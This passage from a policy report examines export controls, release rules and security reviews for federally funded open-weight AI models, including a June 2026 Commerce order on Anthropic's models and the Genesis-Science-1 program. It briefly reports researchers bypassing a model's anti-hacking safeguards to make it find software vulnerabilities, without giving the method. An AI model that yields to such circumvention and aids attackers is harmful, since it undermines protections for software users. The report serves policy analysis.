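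| Term in the grant | Does the exemption apply before release? |
|---|---|
| A general reminder to obey export law | Yes |
| The agency can refuse permission to publish | No, until the agency gives permission |
| No foreign citizens may work on the project | No, until the restriction ends |
| Federal or national laboratory scientists go through their employer's own release review | Yes |
| The group must test the model, but the agency cannot block release | Probably, though the rule does not mention tests |

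The university does not automatically need a license if it loses the exemption. Whether it needs one depends on the technology, who will receive it and what they will do with it. But sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen counts as an export even inside the United States, so the university's foreign students could be affected. The exemption applies again once the agency has lifted its restrictions and the group is free to publish.

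Staged release, one of the milder restrictions NTIA considered, could bring the weights under export rules that would not have applied if the university had put them online. This is because the university has not published the weights in the legal sense if it gives them only to approved researchers and forbids them to pass the files on.

A license requirement makes a known holder get permission before transferring something. Before release, the university is the only holder of the weights. Afterwards there may be thousands of holders, many of them abroad and most of them unknown, and the rules no longer cover the weights because they have been published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after release, but only at the right chokepoints. The chips needed to run a large model are an obvious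 candidate.

Even before release, Commerce has little power to restrict weights, because publishing them removes them from the export rules. It would have to change the exemption for published material or order a particular developer to get a license. The exemption already excludes some encryption software and computer files used to make gun parts, so excluding certain weights would have precedent. The Biden administration chose not to do so. Its January 2025 rule on AI exports controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but not published weights, as the forum post *The Open Weight Paradox* points out. The Trump administration then declined to enforce the rule.

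### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026 Commerce imposed a license requirement on closed models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

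On June 12 Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by the leading developers.

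The order lasted 18 days. On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, letting them use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the license requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Commerce based the order on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the order's worldwide scope unprecedented. It also notes that BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. It adds that Congress is considering a bill to let BIS control remote access, which suggests BIS lacked that power.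 An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

This episode is a poor precedent for open models because it depended on Anthropic still having the weights. Anthropic could suspend access, restore it to selected users and add a filter, none of which the university could do after posting its model. An order issued before an open release would avoid the weakest part of Commerce's legal argument, because sending someone a file of weights is much closer to an ordinary export than letting them query a remote server. But it would face the exemptions for published work and fundamental research, which did not help a company selling a closed product.

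The order also looks doubtful under NTIA's test. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one working attack in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. If the finding is right, the reported technique added almost nothing to what hackers could already do, although Commerce may have been worried about what else people could get out of Fable 5.

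### Policy since 2024

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. His July 2025 AI Action Plan favored open models, partly because they could become the standard in business and research worldwide. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised them a supportive environment, including better access to computing for academics through NAIRR. It also called for federally funded researchers to disclose nonsensitive datasets used by their AI models. This is close to NTIA's option of promoting openness, though the plan kept some monitoring by having the Commerce Department's AI testing center evaluate advanced models for security risks. The plan set no rule for a model that an agency has funded and then finds to be dangerous.

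An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government over the release of the most advanced models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not published its framework, and it was unclear which models the framework covered.

Some administration officials have also suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The article opposes a ban but argues that any government risk review should include open models, and that their ordinary use is risky too. Such a review would suit federally funded models fairly well, since an agency could conduct it as part of a grant it already manages.

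Opponents of restriction object on practical grounds. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for the government to drop ineffective export controls and preserve a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, warns that export controls would force developers to check users' identities, which would destroy open access while doing little about foreign risks. It favors judging each model separately. A later Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would steer other countries towards Chinese models and probably not slow China down.

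Legal protection for open weights also has supporters, including the Manhattan Institute, which has proposed a safe harbor. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should have First Amendment protections either way. An agency that wants a veto over funded releases could provide similar protections by publishing its criteria, setting a deadline for its decision and allowing appeals.

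### Have NTIA's conditions for acting been met?

Nobody can say strictly whether NTIA's conclusion still holds, because the government does not appear to have published the thresholds that NTIA recommended. The evidence on hacking has changed since 2024, when NTIA was unsure whether open models would help attackers much. By 2026, the best open models could carry out long attacks on simulated company networks. AISI estimates that they trail closed models by four to seven months, which leaves officials very little time to write a rule between a hacking capability appearing in closed models and open models matching it.

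But to justify restriction, the risk has to come from the release itself. For a general-purpose American model less capable than the leading Chinese ones, the case for restriction is weaker than it was in 2024, since anyone can already download something better. The benefits of release have probably grown, too. NTIA hoped that American open models would spread abroad and strengthen ties with allies, which matters more now that the main alternative is Chinese. A model like this doesn't meet NTIA's conditions for restriction, regardless of who funded it.

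A federally funded model that matched the best closed models at hacking could well meet the conditions for restriction. Its release would give people abilities that no open model yet had, and the time to restrict it would be before anyone posted the weights. Officials would still have to weigh the help to attackers against the benefit to defenders, but NTIA had this situation in mind when it told the government to keep the option of restriction.

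The heat-shield model is harder to classify because it is too small and specialized to meet NTIA's definition. But NTIA said officials should look at factors besides size, including the confidentiality of the training data and how difficult the data would be to reproduce. The heat-shield model would deserve close review on both counts, and the Department of Energy could start without waiting for national thresholds. It could decide before training which measurements the laboratory may use, and have the laboratory's own reviewers test how much of the data an outsider could recover from the finished model. Under section 734.8, the laboratory's scientists would not lose their fundamental research exemption because of such a review.

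## How do federal agencies handle security in the open models they support?

The Department of Energy is helping to build an open-weight model from its laboratories' scientific material, so it faces a version of the heat-shield problem in practice. Most of the controls it has announced cover what goes into the model, and it has said much less about checking the finished weights before release. NSF pays for fully open models, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has stopped researchers from publishing models trained on certain genetic data.

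### What the Genesis Mission order requires

The department's open models belong to the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. President Trump created it on November 24, 2025, with the White House executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The department is to build a platform that combines its supercomputers, federal scientific datasets and AI models for particular sciences.

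The platform must meet federal rules on classification, cybersecurity and supply chains. The department must vet everyone who seeks access and set "uniform and stringent" procedures for outside collaborators who use its data, models or computers. These procedures must cover privacy law and export controls. The order asks the president's science adviser to look for opportunities to work with other countries, but it has no separate rule for foreign collaborators, who would presumably go through the same vetting as American ones.

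The Department of Energy is stricter about foreign partners in its Genesis Mission grants, which are separate from its open models program. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), a foreign institution can join but not lead a team, and the application should show in detail that the institution has skills or resources that no potential American partner has. Applicants must also disclose their foreign connections.

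All these requirements concern people who want to use the platform or join a project. The order does not mention publishing weights, although the model-sharing agreements and licensing policies it calls for could set rules on publication. Partnerships are supposed to protect federal research assets and "maximize public benefit", but the order gives the department no guidance for cases where an open release would serve one aim at the expense of the other.

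Congress has not required the Department of Energy to release model weights publicly. In 2025, Congress gave the department $150 million for scientific AI models. The department must provide these models to the scientific community through programs and infrastructure that include cloud computing, according to its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025). It could arguably do that by running a model on its own servers for approved scientists.

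In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) raise concerns about dual-use science, meaning research that can do harm as well as good. Their main example is biology, where AI and automated laboratories could make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens. President Trump ordered new safety rules for such research in May 2025, but several were unfinished when Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote. They also point out that federal rules clearly cover federally funded research but may not cover a private scientist who combines a federal model with independent laboratory work.

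Their commentary is about a platform with controlled access, where the department could refuse the private scientist an account or review what they had done. Open weights make the problem harder because the department will probably never know if the scientist downloads them.

### Genesis-Science-1

On July 22, 2026, the Department of Energy and Arcee AI, an American developer of open-weight models, announced Genesis-Science-1 (GS1). The department followed on August 7 with the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which invites outside organizations to contribute to GS1 and later models (Department of Energy, 2026).

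According to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), GS1 will be a language model with roughly a trillion parameters, connected to software that lets it carry out long computing jobs. Its first uses will include modernizing supercomputer code, analyzing experiments, and working on materials and energy. A scientist might give it an old Fortran program and a half-finished set of simulations, then ask it to work out which results to trust and run the remaining simulations.

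According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, Arcee will curate the training data, train Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), and run the evaluation and release. Arcee says it has also secured the computing. The national laboratories will supply scientific material, define the tasks GS1 should be able to do, and check its results. The announcements don't include a dollar figure or identify who ultimately pays for the computing. GS1 therefore counts as federally funded because the government contributes data and staff, and it is unclear whether Arcee receives any federal money.

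The department has a different arrangement with another American company, Reflection AI, which will supply the national laboratories with open models and use the department's computing, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*.

The partners plan to release GS1's weights, a technical report, and examples of the simulated research settings in which it trains. They do not list the training data among the planned releases, so GS1 will probably be open-weight but not fully open. Arcee promised the release for 2026. In August, FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* described GS1 as still under development, and the weights do not appear to have come out by early December.

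Arcee has not announced a license for GS1. VentureBeat reported that the company released an earlier model, Trinity-Large-Thinking, under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows anyone to modify the model and use it commercially. If Arcee releases GS1 under the same license, a Chinese military laboratory could use it without breaking the license.

### Controls on what goes into the model

Suppose a university wants to contribute ten years of records from a fusion experiment. It applies through a website that Argonne National Laboratory hosts, where it submits only a description of the records and states how the program may handle them. This safeguard is useful because reviewers can turn down a sensitive dataset without holding a copy that someone could steal.

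The application then has to pass five gates: scientific fit, rights and handling, expert and evaluation readiness, technical integration, and final selection. The Department of Energy governs this review, with input from universities, national laboratories and companies. The department names the gates but doesn't give the criteria for passing them. Only "rights and handling" clearly concerns protecting the material, and it may be mostly about ownership.

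The strongest control is the department's separate release review. Arcee says that materials enter the program only after this review. If reviewers have already cleared a dataset for the public, a model that reproduces it reveals nothing the department meant to withhold. This largely answers the claim that open models expose sensitive federal data.

It does not resolve the security concern, because datasets that are harmless individually can be sensitive in combination, as with the heat-shield measurements. The gates apply to individual applications, and the department has not described any review of the whole collection.

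Arcee also wants material that scientists seldom publish. It says the most useful contributions are often messy, with partial runs, compiler errors and records of what went wrong. Knowing which simulations failed, and why, can save another laboratory months of work. GS1 could give a Chinese laboratory some of the know-how it would otherwise get only by working with American scientists, which NSF's ban on collaboration is meant to prevent. This hardly matters for climate simulations, but it could for simulations of shock waves in metal.

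A company might let Arcee train on its data under handling terms that forbid anyone to publish it. Arcee can keep the files private, but it can't stop someone who downloads GS1 from getting the model to reproduce the data. The safest rule would be to accept data only from contributors who could tolerate its publication.

### Controls on how the laboratories use it

According to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*, people will approve decisions that involve safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and GS1 will not have blanket access to the department's systems. Approved tools will run in isolated environments, and software will record every prompt, tool call and code change. These safeguards appear in a description of how GS1 will do scientific work, so "publication" most likely refers to its scientific results, although it could also cover the release of the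 model's weights.

These are sensible precautions against GS1 damaging a laboratory's systems or producing a bad result, but they do not constrain anyone else who downloads the weights. The Department of Energy acknowledges that those who run an open model have to design and enforce their own controls, and a PLA laboratory would not design its controls to protect the United States.

### Will anyone test the finished weights?

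The program will test GS1 extensively for scientific quality. Contributors can supply tasks that Arcee keeps out of the training data, and scientists will judge whether the model's answers are sound and reproducible. But a model can pass all of these tests and still help an attacker or reveal unpublished data.

The public plans for GS1 do not describe a security test of the finished weights or specify who could stop the release if a test went badly. Neither partner appears to have published such a test. Arcee is responsible for the release, and the department presumably has some influence through the terms on which it supplies material.

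The Department of Energy may still be planning a test. Its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, says the team creates benchmarks to test each model's safety and scientific validity. The statement covers Genesis Mission models in general. It does not define safety or make release depend on the result.

A good test of dangerous abilities would measure how much risk GS1 adds beyond the best open-weight model already available. Before the test, testers would have to retrain GS1 on hacking or weapons tasks, as an attacker could.

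To test for leaks, they could give GS1 the first half of some unpublished records from its training data, see how accurately it completes them, and then do the same with similar records it was not trained on. If GS1 did much better on the training records, it would probably have memorized some of them. Arcee could put the results in the technical report it has already promised, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

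### NSF's support for fully open models

In August 2025 NSF committed $75 million to a project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, and the chipmaker NVIDIA added $77 million. Ai2 is to create a "fully open suite" of models for American scientists. The award runs until July 2030, and NSF had obligated about $18 million of its share by June 2026, according to a copy of the award record for NSF's *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*. Ai2 announced in *Open by design* (2026) that the project's own computing cluster began operating in May 2026.

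Ai2 has already released several models with this support. Its *NSF OMAI* page lists Molmo 2, which analyzes images and video and comes with its training data and code, and Olmo Hybrid, a fully open language model with 7 billion parameters. On November 30, Ai2 also released the five very small language models described in *Introducing Olmicro*, along with snapshots saved during training. It is unclear whether the NSF award paid for these models.

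NSF's announcement mentions no security conditions on the models, such as a test before release or limits on who may use them. NSF's ordinary research security rules still apply to the people on the project.

The scientific case for this much openness is strong. Yuan He, then a researcher at Oxford, used Olmo to study how a model's handling of facts depends on how often names and other entities appear in its training data. With only the weights, he could not have traced the model's mistakes to the data. Publishing the data also lets outsiders check it for sensitive material, although by then the data can't be withdrawn.

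Openness also saves other developers a lot of work. Ai2 estimates that up to 82 percent of the effort in some training projects goes into exploration rather than the final model, and others can skip experiments that Ai2 has documented. A Chinese laboratory can skip them too, which probably helps it more than the weights of models this small.

NSF's approach looks reasonable for the models so far, but it may look less so by 2030. One of the project's first applications is predicting what proteins do, which helps in medicine and could eventually help someone design a toxin. NSF has not announced any level of ability at which it would reconsider full release.

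### NIH's limits on models trained on genomic data

NIH holds large collections of human genetic data that researchers can use only with its approval, because the records could expose private facts about the people who gave samples. On March 28, 2025, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* extended the same protection to generative models trained on the data.

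The notice classifies a model's parameters as a "data derivative", which puts them under the agreement that researchers sign to get the data. Researchers may train a model if NIH has approved that use. They may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it when the project closes, although they can ask to renew the project. The restriction comes from the data agreement, so it applies even if a company paid for all the training.

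NIH banned sharing because models can memorize and leak their training data. In a related notice, it called the ban a temporary pause and asked for advice on safeguards. In December, NIH (2025) proposed revising its wider genomic data policy.

NIH wrote the rule to protect patients' privacy, but it would also largely keep models away from China's military. According to the University of Pittsburgh, NIH also prohibits countries of concern from using these data collections, so a Chinese institution should not be able to become an approved collaborator. The Department of Energy could use a similar agreement for a model trained on unpublished weapons-related measurements.

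These restrictions make scientific results considerably harder to check. If a team publishes a surprising result from its model, most other researchers cannot examine that model, and even the original team cannot return to it after the project closes. Another group could get approval for the data and train its own version, but that is expensive and may not reproduce the same errors. The deletion rule seems harder to justify than the limit on sharing, because a secure archive could keep the model available to approved researchers.

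### Options between full release and secrecy

An agency has at least five options between publishing everything and keeping a model secret. They answer different parts of the security case:

| Option | Which security claim it answers | Cost to reproducibility and outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude sensitive data | Exposure of federal data | Low |
| Test before release | Military adaptation and exposure of data | Low, if testers publish their results |
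| Give access only to vetted users | All four, unless the weights leak | High |
| Delay the release | Saved computing and military adaptation, for a time | Moderate |
| Bar certain users in the license | None reliably | Low |

Excluding sensitive data restricts outside researchers the least, because an agency that has cleared all the training data can publish it with the weights. But the model may be worse at the specialized work the laboratories wanted it for, and reviewers have to predict before training what a combination of datasets will reveal.

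Testing catches some of what other safeguards miss, so the two work well together. It adds weeks or months to a project, but outsiders can check the results if they are published. A clean result is only moderately reassuring, because a determined laboratory may extract data using a method the testers did not try. Testing also achieves little unless someone has the authority to withhold a model that fails, but a university that gives its funder that authority puts its fundamental research status at risk.

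Vetted access is the only option that also addresses the complaint about subsidizing a competitor, because under all the others China could download the model for free. It suits the heat-shield model well, and the Genesis Mission platform could provide it. Approved scientists could run the model on the department's computers without receiving the weights, which would make leaks less likely. The department would have to limit the number of queries to prevent distillation.

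Vetting researchers lets the agency choose its own critics. Independent researchers have found many of the known faults in AI models, but a vetting system tends to favor people at large institutions with time for the paperwork. The department could reduce this problem by approving some researchers to look for faults and letting them publish what they find.

Delaying a model's release helps only while the model is ahead of its rivals. Holding back a general model for a year would probably achieve little after the first several months, because open-weight models follow closed ones so closely in hacking ability. A shorter delay could be worthwhile if the agency used the time to give defenders early access. A delay would do almost nothing for the heat-shield model, whose measurements could stay sensitive for decades. During any delay, other scientists could read the paper but could not check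 its claims against the model.

Meta's experience with ChatBIT suggests that a license barring military users is the weakest option. It might deter a Chinese company that does business in the United States. But a clause that forbids users to pass the weights to certain organizations could, like a staged release, bring the weights under export rules. The university could then need an export license for a model it had already put online.
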